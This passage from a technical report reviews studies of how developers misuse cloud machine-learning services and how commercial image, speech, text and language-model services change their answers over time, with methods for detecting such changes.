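| Calling the wrong function | 6 of 52 (text in images), 5 of 57 (objects), 4 of 86 (sentiment) | No clear account of the accuracy gap between the two text functions |
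| Misreading the output | 24 of 62 | Google explained the rule |
| Not checking the input | 206 of 360 | Usage limits, backed by an error when the input breaks them |
| Waiting idly for an asynchronous call | 7 of 9 (Google speech recognition) | The longer inputs allowed, but no figure for the loss of speed |
| Making separate calls where one combined call would do | 18 of 20 | No gap reported |
| Making calls the application could skip | 15 of 60 (speech synthesis), 3 of 120 (images) | No gap reported |
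| Sending oversized images | 106 of 120 | A recommended size from Google, none from Amazon |
| Sending many tiny inputs, each billed as a full unit | Up to 6 | No gap reported |

Google's two text functions are the clearest case of missing documentation. One was for short text, such as a street sign, and the other was for dense documents. Wan and colleagues found that the first misread about 18 percent of handwritten paragraphs, while the second made almost no mistakes on them. Developers could learn the size of this failure limit only by measuring it.

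Missing documentation only partly explains the misuse of asynchronous calls. These calls let a program do other work while the service processes a long recording, but most of the applications just waited for the answer. A 30-second voicemail took 16.5 seconds with an asynchronous call and 8.9 seconds with an ordinary one, a difference Google had not published. However, making an asynchronous call and then doing nothing until it returns is also an ordinary coding mistake.

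Some of the other mistakes had little to do with documentation. One game extension used Google's paid speech synthesis to generate the words "Exiting application" again and again, when the developer could have recorded them once. Another program sent a screenshot to a cloud AI service every second to check whether a game's screen had locked.

Mistakes with sentiment scores and image sizes suggest that documentation alone is not enough. Google had explained how to combine the two sentiment numbers, but 39 percent of the applications still got it wrong. It had also recommended images of 640×480 pixels, but only 9 of the 120 image applications shrank every large picture before sending it. Both pages may have been hard to find, and Google gave little reason for the recommended image size.

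Most of the applications in this study were young, and Wan and colleagues could not tell how many had real users. A company with paying customers and a testing team might catch more of these faults.

### What practitioners blame

Ben Amor, Abdellatif and Ghaleb (2025), in *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses*, extended the list to 20 misuses. They drew on 39 research papers, provider documentation, developer forums and 87 open-source projects, and found 290 occurrences in the projects. Many of the misuses, such as failing to save progress during training, affect only developers who train their own models on a provider's computers, not those who call a finished model.

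Ben Amor and colleagues also asked 50 practitioners why misuses happen. Their answers come closer to the question of cause than anything in the code:

- lack of understanding of what the service can do (58 percent)
- lack of documentation (50 percent)
- lack of awareness of good practice (50 percent)
- poor code review (44 percent)
- tight deadlines (34 percent)
- services that change too fast to keep up with (30 percent)

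Respondents picked from the researchers' list of reasons, and nobody used the "Other" box. Half blamed the documentation, but picking that reason from a list is weaker evidence than naming it unprompted. Only 50 of the 421 people invited (12 percent) responded.

The misuse respondents encountered most often was poor handling of limits on the number of requests. Ben Amor and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may be responsible, but providers document these limits precisely, which makes that explanation doubtful.

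### Programs that look for misuses

The studies of application code led to tools that check it automatically. The simplest tools read a program without running it. Wan and colleagues wrote one that tracks the two numbers returned by Google's sentiment function and reports a fault if the program never uses both. It flagged 360 of 975 Python applications, and 29 of the 30 reports they reviewed by hand were right.

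The same checker did much worse when Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) tested it in *MLmisFinder*. On their own sample of 68 projects, only 17.3 percent of its reports were correct. They blame rules tied too closely to particular Google functions. The two tests used different samples and different judges, so the drop is mainly a reason not to assume that a checker's accuracy will carry over to new code.

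Their own tool, MLmisFinder, detects seven misuses. On 107 projects that three people had reviewed by hand, it reached 96.7 percent precision and 97 percent recall. Run on 817 projects, it reported that 98 percent ignored data drift, which occurs when incoming data gradually departs from the data that trained the model. That figure comes from a crude rule. The tool flags any project that does not import and use a drift-monitoring library, so it misses monitoring that happens elsewhere, as its developers acknowledge. Users of a hosted model also cannot fully check for drift. Rosa could compare this month's photos with last month's, but not with training images that the provider has never described.

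Other tools run the application. *Automated Testing of Software that Uses Machine Learning APIs* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Keeper to address a problem specific to this kind of software, where a test needs realistic photos and someone to judge the answers. Keeper works out which label would send the program down each of its paths. For a fire alarm that goes off when one of the top three labels contains "fire", it searches the web for pictures of fire and feeds them to the application. If too many of them fail to set off the alarm, Keeper reports a failure and tries changes to the code. Here it finds that the service often returns "flame" and suggests that the program check for both words.

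*Keeper*, the longer journal version (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reports 74 previously unknown failures and 19 inefficient coding patterns in 56 of 104 applications. About 78 percent of the users surveyed agreed with what Keeper counted as a failure. The web pictures stand in for those an application's own users would send, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the application can handle blurred phone photos.

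The fire alarm is a real application called Phoenix, and it shows how hard it is to assign blame. In 2021 the group had said instead that the program should have called object detection, because classification overlooks small flames. The program could have both faults. A published list of labels would have helped with the missing word, and a warning about small objects with the choice of function. A developer might have found both problems without either document by checking the labels returned for a dozen photos of fires.

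### The same questions about language models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow*, collected 2,874 posts dated up to January 2025. Developers asked about the cost of tokens, the wording of prompts and text too long for the model. Some problems came from changes OpenAI made. When it retired text-davinci-003, for example, developers had to rewrite their code for gpt-3.5-turbo. Three quarters of the questions about the chat service had no accepted answer, as did 95 percent of those about GPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' software.

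Chen and colleagues recommend better documentation and version management. Their raters agreed far more than those in the image study, with kappas above 0.8, but their task was easier because they only had to decide whether a post concerned OpenAI's services and which product it was about, and posts usually name the product. They did not have to decide whether missing documentation had caused the problem.

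*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* examined 100 projects that call language models, as they stood in May 2024, and found more than three types of defect in 77 percent of them. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) define nine "smells", coding habits that make trouble more likely without necessarily causing a fault. They include calling a model by an alias instead of a snapshot, leaving the temperature at its default, and setting no limit on the length of the answer. Their checker found at least one smell in 73.5 percent of 692 open-source projects. In a hand-checked sample of 381 files, 91.3 percent of its reports were right and it caught 71.8 percent of the smells.

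Developers who use an alias are mostly ignoring advice, since OpenAI has long told them to pin a version. But to follow that advice, they need to know which names refer to fixed snapshots. A checker that looked for a date in the name would pass `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` and flag `gpt-4o`, but it would also flag `gpt-6-astra`, which may or may not be a snapshot.

The rule about temperature has become outdated faster. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues advise developers to set temperature explicitly, but note that some newer models no longer accept the setting. A developer who removed it for GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI advises, could fail the check. Research on misuse should be versioned and dated like the services it covers.

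### What it would take to show that documentation is the cause

None of these studies can show that missing documentation caused the mistakes. Forum posts come only from people who got stuck and chose to ask, so they don't show how many others found the answer in the documentation or had no difficulty with the service. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (2024) has the same limitation, even though it drew on 29,057 questions from OpenAI's developer forum.

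Code has the opposite weakness, because it shows the mistake but not what the developer had read. JournalBot's developer may never have opened Google's page on sentiment, may have read it and forgotten it, or may have copied the code from a tutorial. Better documentation would help in only some of these cases. New services also tend to attract inexperienced users while their documentation is still thin, so mistakes and thin documentation could occur together even if neither caused the other.

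Researchers could run an easy, partial test of documentation's effect by counting questions about Rekognition's labels before and after Amazon published its list in 2021, and comparing them with questions about a service that published no list. If questions fell only for Rekognition, that would be better evidence than any of the totals above, although other changes at Amazon in the same period could also have affected the counts.

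A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers would randomly give developers either the provider's existing documentation or a version that adds only the missing facts, such as the 18 percent error rate on handwritten paragraphs. Both groups would need to use the same frozen model, or recorded answers from it, in case the provider updated the service during the experiment. The tasks should include known traps, like the fridge photo and the sentiment score, and the researchers should test the finished applications on inputs the developers had not seen.

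To help explain the result, the researchers could log the pages each person opened, which would separate facts that were missing from facts that nobody read. They could also show a third group the same facts as a warning in the code editor when they write the call, to test whether the place matters more than the wording. They would have to decide whether to allow AI coding assistants, because a developer who relies on one may never open the documentation. Chen and colleagues think such tools are one reason programmers now ask fewer questions on Stack Overflow.

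The number of participants depends on how common the mistake is. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 39 percent of developers misread sentiment scores and better documentation halved that share, a study would need about 82 people per group to detect the difference. Detecting a halving of the 9 percent who choose the wrong image function would take about 480 per group.

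## Repeated tests of vision, speech and text services

Outsiders can check whether a service has changed by sending it the same inputs on different dates and comparing the answers. Researchers have done this with commercial image, speech and text services since 2018. Many of the services changed, and some got worse. Changes in overall accuracy often understated how many answers had changed, because an update would correct some answers and introduce errors in others.

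### The same photographs over eleven months

For their 2019 study, Cummaudo and colleagues tested the image services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on three sets of photographs:

- 30 that the lead author took in one afternoon
- 1,650 from the personal collections of their research group
- 5,000 from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes that researchers use to test image models

Testing over the eleven months took place in two runs, from April to August 2018 and from November 2018 to March 2019. A script sent the smallest set nine times, about every 12 days, and each of the larger sets 22 times, about every 8 days. The team kept the label with the highest confidence score from each reply.

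Most answers stayed the same. One service, which the study calls A, changed its top label for 16.19 percent of the research group's photos and 5.85 percent of the COCO photos. When the top label did not change, its score changed by no more than about 0.00001. The difference between the two photo sets matters more, because a developer who had tested only on COCO would have seen about a third of the change that affected ordinary personal photos.

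Cummaudo and colleagues concealed which company ran each service, but their descriptions reveal it. Service C's function is called "Detect Labels", as Amazon's is, and service B sorts images into the 86 categories that Microsoft used, which leaves Google as service A. Google Cloud's release notes list new logo and text-recognition models in September 2018, but no new labelling model during either run. If service A was Google's, its labels changed without an announcement.

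### How far the services agreed

All three services gave the same top label to 3.33 percent of the images in the smallest set, 2.73 percent in the middle set and 4.68 percent in the COCO set. Pairs of services agreed on the top label for between 6.67 and 20.9 percent of images.

These figures overstate the disagreement, because Cummaudo and colleagues compared the exact wording of the labels. "Car" and "automobile" counted as different answers, as did "clothes" and "clothing". Two services that both returned "carrot" and "spoon", but in opposite order, also counted as disagreeing. But service C gave several labels the same highest score on more than half of the images, and a match with any of them counted as agreement.

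A comparison by meaning would therefore show more agreement, but some differences would remain. For one photo of people, service A's top label was "conversation", which neither of the other services included in its first 15 labels. A's first 15 labels did not include "person".

Exact matching is still a fair test of code that, like Rosa's, searches for a particular word. Two of the services changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study, which is enough to break a case-sensitive search.

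One service labelled a white pixel "microwave oven", a separate problem that did not involve an update. Cummaudo and colleagues recommend that a service return an "insufficient information" error for such an image.

### Sixty-three pairs of service and dataset

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of test to many more services. Its dataset contains 1,761,417 predictions that commercial services made between 2020 and 2022. It covers six tasks, with three services for each: recognising spoken commands, judging whether a review is positive, naming the emotion in a face, listing the objects in a photo, reading text in a photo, and finding names in a text. The first three tasks have four test sets each and the others have three, giving 63 pairs of service and test set. Performance shifted in more than 60 percent of the pairs.

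Three of their measures are useful to anyone repeating such a test. Let f(x,t) be the label a service gives input x at time t, and q(x,t) its confidence score. Let D be the test set and |D| its number of inputs.

**Prediction overlap** is the share of inputs that get the same label on both dates:

PO(t₁,t₂) = (number of x in D with f(x,t₁) = f(x,t₂)) / |D|

**Confidence movement** is the average change in score among the inputs whose label stayed the same. If S is the set of those inputs:

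CM(t₁,t₂) = Σ [q(x,t₂) − q(x,t₁)] / |S|, summed over all x in S

(The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but its results count a rise as positive, as here.)

**Group disparity** is the gap between the groups that the service handles best and worst. If aᵢ(t) is the accuracy for group i, such as speakers with a French accent:

GD(t) = maxᵢ aᵢ(t) − minᵢ aᵢ(t)

A service can have a low disparity between groups and still be inaccurate. On a set of spoken digits in 2020, Google's speech service had the smallest gap between accents and also the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy later improved greatly, but the gap widened.

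The accuracies in the table are percentages. The last column averages the share of changed answers over the three possible pairs of years.

| Service and test set | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, spoken digits (DIGIT) | 30.1 | 54.3 | 52.8 | 17.9 |
| Microsoft, spoken digits (DIGIT) | 82.7 | 81.1 | 78.3 | 19.4 |
| IBM, spoken digits (AMNIST) | 98.3 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 6.5 |
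| IBM, short commands (CMD) | 80.6 | 80.6 | 90.9 | 8.0 |
| Amazon, film reviews (IMDB) | 79.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 11.4 |
| Baidu, film reviews (IMDB) | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 0.0 |

Tests spaced too far apart can miss a temporary drop in accuracy. IBM's accuracy on AMNIST fell by seven points and then recovered, so a developer who tested only in 2020 and 2022 would not have noticed. Baidu's service was completely stable, but its accuracy on English film reviews was little better than chance.

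The largest fall was in object labelling, where Everypixel, a smaller provider, dropped from 47 to 27 percent accuracy on COCO between autumn 2020 and spring 2022, while Google improved by one point. A customer who had chosen Everypixel because it was more accurate than Google would have had the worse service by spring 2022. In this task, the accuracy for one image is the number of correct labels returned, divided by the number of different labels in the service's answer and the true answer combined. For example, a service that returns "dog" and "ball" for a photo of a dog and a child scores 1/3.

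The 60 percent figure combines two different groups. Almost every service changed on the tasks that call for a list of objects, characters or names, where each answer has more that can change. The other 36 pairs, which call for a single label, were steadier. For 14 of them, the published accuracy differed by more than one point between two of the three years.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the list-type tests in August 2022, about six months after the previous round, IBM's accuracy at finding names in one set of texts had fallen from 50 to 45 percent. The object-labelling services had hardly changed.

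Since the inputs stayed the same, any difference must have come from the service, but it could have been random variation rather than an update. *mu-bench* (2026), a benchmark of speech transcription, tested for such variation by sending every recording twice in immediate succession. Google, Microsoft's Azure and Deepgram changed at most 0.3 percent of their transcripts. If the older services were as steady as these three, random variation cannot explain shifts of 10 or 20 percent. ElevenLabs changed 20 percent and OpenAI 45 percent, although their error rates moved by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who tests those two for updates needs to measure this variation first.

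HAPI's test sets also limit how far its results apply to real applications. The speech recordings have almost no background noise, and most of the texts are short. A service might have improved on noisy phone calls while getting worse on clean recordings, or the reverse.

### Steady accuracy, different answers

Suppose a service sorts 1,000 reviews into positive and negative and gets 900 right. After an update, it corrects 50 of its 100 errors but misclassifies 50 reviews it used to get right. Its accuracy is still 90 percent, but 100 answers have changed, so the prediction overlap is 900/1,000, or 0.90.

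With only two possible labels, every changed answer goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If c is the share of answers that changed and Δ the change in accuracy, then

share newly wrong = (c − Δ)/2
share newly right = (c + Δ)/2

In the example, c is 0.10 and Δ is 0, so both shares are 5 percent. Amazon's results on the 25,000 film reviews in HAPI are similar. On average, 11.4 percent of the answers differed between two years, while accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. The service therefore got roughly 1,500 reviews wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected its answers on roughly 1,340 others.

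A company that only charts the share of positive reviews each month may not notice this change, but one that acts on each review will now mishandle some that it handled correctly before. Its own tests may also fail on examples that used to pass. Comparing two years' charts is risky too, because some of the apparent change in customers' opinions could come from the model.

### What a new score does to human reviewers

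Many applications accept an answer automatically if its confidence score is high enough and send the rest to a person. Suppose a company processes 1,000 reviews a day with a threshold of 0.90. At first, 600 reviews score 0.97, 250 score 0.92 and 150 score 0.80, so people check those 150. An update then lowers every score by 0.05 without changing any labels.

| Reviews | Score before | Score after | Checked before | Checked after |
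|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | No | No |
| 250 | 0.92 | 0.87 | No | Yes |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |

The staff now have 400 reviews to check. At two minutes each, their work rises from 5 hours a day to more than 13, although the service is exactly as accurate as before. Drops of this size do happen. According to the figures in *HAPI*, the scores of Amazon's sentiment service on film reviews fell by an average of 7.8 points where the label stayed the same. (The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about the direction, and the figures fit the caption.)

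A rise in scores is more dangerous than a fall because nobody complains about having fewer reviews to check. If the update had added 0.11 to each score, up to a maximum of 1, the 150 doubtful reviews would have reached 0.91 and nobody would have checked them. From 2020 to 2021, the scores Microsoft's speech service gave on the DIGIT recordings rose by 31.7 points where the label was unchanged, while its accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

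If all scores move by the same amount, the company can move its threshold by that amount too, in this case from 0.90 to 0.85. But an update may change scores unevenly, so it is safer to run a labelled test set through the new model and pick the threshold at which the accepted answers are accurate enough.

### Measuring a change with fewer calls

Each test call costs money, and measuring a change in detail takes many calls. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce that number in *Did the Model Change?*. They had compared 36 pairs of service and dataset between 2020 and 2021, and accuracy had changed by more than one point in 12 of them. HAPI later followed the same single-label pairs for another year.

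The researchers measure change with a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C(i,j) is the share of all inputs that belong to class i and that the service labels j. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one shows which mistakes became more or less common, and the diagonal entries of the result add up to the change in accuracy. One major cause of IBM's seven-point fall in accuracy on spoken digits was that the service had begun to label "four" as "five". This error could corrupt card numbers taken by voice but would not affect a phone menu with only three options.

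Their method, MASA, spends more calls on the inputs where the service's answers vary most:

1. Divide a labelled test set into groups by true label and difficulty. A cheap open-source model can supply a rough estimate of difficulty.
2. Send two inputs from each group to the service.
3. Estimate the uncertainty of each group from the answers so far. The formula is σ² = 1 − Σⱼ Pⱼ², where Pⱼ is the share of the group's inputs that get label j. If every answer is the same, σ² is 0.
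4. Send one more input from the group where a further answer should help most. That favours groups that are large, uncertain or thinly sampled.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then combine the groups in proportion to their size and subtract the old matrix.

The ideal number of calls for a group is proportional to pσ, where p is the group's share of the test set. Suppose 80 percent of Rosa's dog photos are easy, and the service labels 98 percent of them "dog" and 2 percent "cat". The other 20 percent are hard, and the service's answers split evenly between the two labels. Then σ is about 0.20 for the easy photos and 0.71 for the hard ones. With 1,000 calls, the ideal split is about 528 for easy photos and 472 for hard ones, whereas a random sample would use about 800 and 200. In this example, the ideal split gives the same precision as a random sample with about a third fewer calls.

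Chen and colleagues tried MASA on the 12 pairs that had shifted, and it needed 51 to 94 percent fewer calls to reach a given precision. For Google's speech service on AMNIST, it needed about 1,100 calls instead of 18,500. At the price HAPI lists for that service, $60 per 10,000 calls, the cost falls from $111 to less than $7.

For a small developer, labelling the test set may cost more than the calls, and MASA does not reduce that work because it needs the true label of every item before it starts. It also needs a confusion matrix from before the update, which a developer cannot measure once the old model is gone. It works only for tasks with a modest number of fixed labels, so it would not help with transcripts or written descriptions.

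### The same portraits three years later

The tests described so far mostly measure whether a service became more or less accurate. Barlas, Krahn and colleagues (2022), in *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, studied how services describe people. In August 2021 they repeated an experiment from October 2018, using the same 597 portraits of adults with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. They retested the services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Imagga and Microsoft, but not the sixth from the original experiment, IBM's, which no longer accepted new users and was about to close.

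Amazon's labels changed the most on a measure that compared each portrait's labels with the gender the person had reported. The researchers counted a portrait as labelled female if it received a larger share of feminine labels than masculine ones.

| Amazon's service | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women labelled as women | 87% | 43% |
| Share of men labelled as men | 23% | 82% |

An application that relied on these labels to find pictures of women would have found about 267 of the 307 women in 2018 but only about 132 in 2021. Overall accuracy would have risen, because the gain for men was larger than the loss for women. Barlas and colleagues also saw a new masculine label, "boy", and suggest that Amazon may have been trying to balance its results, but they could not confirm this.

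Google announced only some of its changes. The gendered labels it withdrew in 2020 were gone, as announced. Labels for age and the label "beauty" had also disappeared, but the announcement covers neither. In 2021 the service gave none of the 597 portraits the replacement label "person", although it had used that label in 2018.

Clarifai continued to infer things that the pictures could not show, giving at least one emotion label to 91 percent of these deliberately neutral faces, up from 76 percent. Like earlier one-off audits of bias, the study also found differences by race. Amazon and Clarifai were less likely to label Black people's gender correctly.

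Two measurements three years apart cannot show when or why a change happened. The services may still apply a label to other pictures even if it no longer appears for these portraits, so the study is better evidence of how the services label portraits than of the full set of labels they use.

### Tests since 2025

Recent repeat tests of these services are narrower than HAPI, but one has a better design. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, measured how well commercial services decide whether two photos show the same person. They collected pictures of 80 celebrities in 2022 and repeated the test in 2024 with new pictures of the same people. Three services, Face++, Luxand and Tencent, gave similar results, but Amazon's Rekognition did better.

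To check whether the new pictures were simply easier, Knott and colleagues sent the 2022 pictures to the 2024 version of Rekognition. The improvement remained, and they conclude that Amazon had probably changed the model. A developer can use the same check when an application's results change, by keeping some old inputs and sending them again. If the service gives the same answers as before, users are probably sending different inputs.

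In text analysis, the clearest case is Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Researchers used it to compare language models by the toxicity of their output. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that Perspective's operators had warned that they could not announce every update and that scores might change without notice. When researchers rescored the same texts, the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark, changed because Perspective's scoring had changed.

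The 2023 paper advises researchers to publish their texts with the date they were scored, and to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model to a benchmark. That advice works only while the service is running. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out that nobody can recover or verify the old scores now that Perspective API has shut down.

Speech researchers have begun to date their results for the same reason. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) compares how services handle speech that a motor disorder has made hard to understand, using tests run on 17 and 18 September 2025. Testing the services so close together makes the comparison fair, but a developer who reads the paper a year later has to repeat the test.

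Replacing a model can also overturn a test result, even when the provider announces the change. In May 2026, OpenAI retired its GPT-4o Audio Preview model in favour of gpt-audio while researchers were studying whether such models can tell a child's age from a recording. According to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), the older model refused to say whether the speaker was over 13 on 94 percent of attempts with one set of clips, and the new one refused on all 924. When asked an open question about age, the new model sometimes requested the clip it had already been sent. The researchers could not rule out a connection fault that kept the audio from reaching the model, but an age check built on the old model would have stopped working either way.

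These audio models are closely related to the language models behind chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall cite studies documenting that the behaviour of those language models also drifts.

### A guard that developers can run themselves

Developers who cannot rely on announcements can automate the repeated test. In *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020), Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues proposed a guard that sits between the application and the service. In their hypothetical example, a developer builds a fall detector for a care home. The detector looks for a "person" whose outline changes quickly from upright to flat. Three months later, the service starts to label some residents "child", and the staff have far more alerts to check by hand.

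To use the guard, Pam would first collect pictures typical of the care home and label them herself. She would also set tolerances for how many labels may appear or disappear and how far a score may move, and choose which labels must always be present. The guard sends the pictures to the service, stores the answers and gives her application a token that stands for the service's current behaviour. The application attaches this token to every request.

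The guard then sends the same pictures again on a schedule, such as once a day. If the answers stay within Pam's tolerances, requests go through as usual. If not, the old token becomes invalid and the application receives an error message describing the change, such as a missing label. Pam can choose a warning or a log entry instead, which would be wiser for a fall detector, because blocking every request would leave the residents without one.

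To test the idea, Cummaudo and colleagues took the replies that one service gave to 6,680 images in November 2018 and March 2019, and picked out 331 images whose answers had changed. The guard detected 1,054 changes in confidence and 2,461 label changes in these images, with 1,334 labels appearing and 1,127 disappearing.

These totals show that the guard can describe a change, but they don't measure how well it would work in practice. All 331 images were known to have changed, so the trial could not measure false alarms. The tolerance for scores was also very tight, at 0.01. For one picture of a sheep, the top label changed from "sheep" to "mammal" and the guard reported an error. But "sheep" was still in the list and its score had risen from 0.962 to 0.982, so an application that searches the whole list for "sheep" would have worked slightly better than before.

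The team also sorted the 331 changes by meaning. The new top label was more general in 78 cases, as with the sheep, and more specific in 62. In the other 191, the new label described another aspect of the picture, for example "photography" instead of "girl". So at least 42 percent of the changes kept the same subject. Rosa could avoid many needless alarms if her guard checked only what her app uses, such as whether "dog" appears anywhere in the list with a score above her threshold.

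Running such a guard on 331 photos would cost about 50 cents a day at the price HAPI lists for Google's image labelling, $15 per 10,000 images. The harder part is choosing photos that represent what users send, and replacing them as that changes.

A guard can detect an update only after it has happened, and only the provider can bring the old model back. On 19 December 2024, Google Cloud announced a new model for Safe Search, the feature that flags adult and other sensitive images. As with the labelling model that August, developers had a 90-day overlap before the new model became the default, and could then request the old one for another 90 days, until about 17 June 2025. In February 2020, Google had announced a Safe Search upgrade only after making it, in a release note that offered no overlap period.

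In the 2024 notice, Google gives the purpose of the change as "to improve quality", but it includes no error rates and doesn't indicate which kinds of image would be rated differently. Developers can test for differences during the overlap, while both models are available. If Rosa used Safe Search to screen uploads, she could send a few hundred holiday photos to both models, look at every photo they rated differently, and adjust her rules before the switch. She would need to see the notice in time, and Google recommends that developers check the release notes periodically. In August 2026 the Safe Search notice was still the newest entry in the release notes, so she would have had to rely on her own tests to detect any later change to these models.

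## Repeated tests of language model services

Repeated tests are harder to interpret for a language model than for an image labeller. Rosa can compare two lists of labels directly, but a language model may describe the same photo differently each time, even if the model hasn't changed. Some researchers give the model tasks with a right answer and compare its scores over time. Others ignore correctness and check whether the statistics of the output have shifted. The statistical tests have found many changes, mostly at hosts of open-weight models, but they rarely show what changed or whether users were worse off.

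### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, one task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* presented this result to a wide audience. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

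The test that appeared to show a sharp drop in GPT-4's accuracy between its March and June versions used 500 numbers, all of them prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100 percent and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, even if neither can distinguish primes from composites. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) gave the same two versions 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Much of the apparent drop was therefore a change in the model's usual guess.

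Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test. They also rechecked a coding task, which is in the last two rows of the table.

| GPT-4's score (percent) | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| The same numbers, without a request to reason step by step | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Programs that pass their tests as returned | 52 | 10 |
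| Programs that pass after removal of the formatting marks | 52 | 70 |

The fall on the mixed set is smaller but still large, and a change in the model's default guess does not fully explain it. If the March version still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must have got about 70 percent of the composites right (2 × 84.0 − 97.6), whereas a model that always guesses "prime" would get none of them right. The two tests may disagree because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would have scored about as well as the March version.

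The prompt also instructed the model to reason step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote 4, usually just the answer. Without that instruction, the two versions were only 8.6 points apart, so most of the gap on this task came from whether the model followed it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes mainly from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which cheaper fine-tuning can change at any time.

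The coding task shows the same distinction more clearly. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for "the code only". The June version of GPT-4 put three backticks and the word "python" before its code and three more backticks after it. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but Python cannot run a program that includes them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 35 of the June version's programs worked, compared with 26 of the March version's.

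Formatting can also make a model appear to improve. In a test of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, GPT-4's exact matches rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent. One reason was that the March version often did not follow the format the surrounding program required, so the program discarded correct answers.

An application that ran the returned code directly would have gone from 26 working programs to 5, even though the model had become better at writing them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for applications in general, a model may still have the ability a developer needs even though the prompt that used to bring it out no longer works.

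The study compared separately named snapshots, so it is not evidence of a silent update. A developer who had pinned the March version would have kept it until OpenAI withdrew it, which at the time meant a few months. Commenting on the dispute over the models' ability, the programmer Simon Willison said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here", a remark he reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2023).

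### Testing whether two endpoints give the same answers

A test of correctness can only find changes on the tasks it includes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests more generally whether two endpoints produce each possible answer with the same probability. Let P(y | x) be the probability that a reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the endpoint under test. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every prompt in the test.

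Nobody can list all possible answers, so the test compares samples. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token, and then calculates

D = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer)

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "cat", "cat" and "car", and the endpoint answers it with "dog", "dog" and "dot". Two answers from the same source match at 7/3 positions on average. Across the two sources, the only match is the final "t" of "cat" and "dot", which gives an average of 2/9. D is therefore 7/3 + 7/3 − 4/9, or about 4.2. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero on average. To find how large D can get by chance, the researchers calculate it for many pairs of samples from the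 reference model.

In trials on models that the researchers had deliberately altered, the test used 10 answers to each of 25 prompts and detected the change 77.4 percent of the time (the median across types of change). The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code from answers to prompts taken from Wikipedia, so the fine-tuning had changed the model's output on unrelated subjects.

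Gao and colleagues then tested hosted copies of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the parameters of these models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. They flagged a hosted copy only if it differed from the original at both full and 16-bit precision.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
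| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

In total, 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's originals. By the researchers' measure, one of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the Llama model it was meant to serve as that model was from GPT-3.5 Turbo. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which had no flagged endpoints. The paper declares this and adds that Together did not see the results before publication.)

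A flag does not mean that the answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Perplexity's sample answers varied less than the original model's, which could result from a different sampling setting or from altered parameters. The findings describe the hosts as they were in 2024, so a developer choosing one now would need to run a new test, though the 2024 tests cost less than a dollar each.

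### Following a single token

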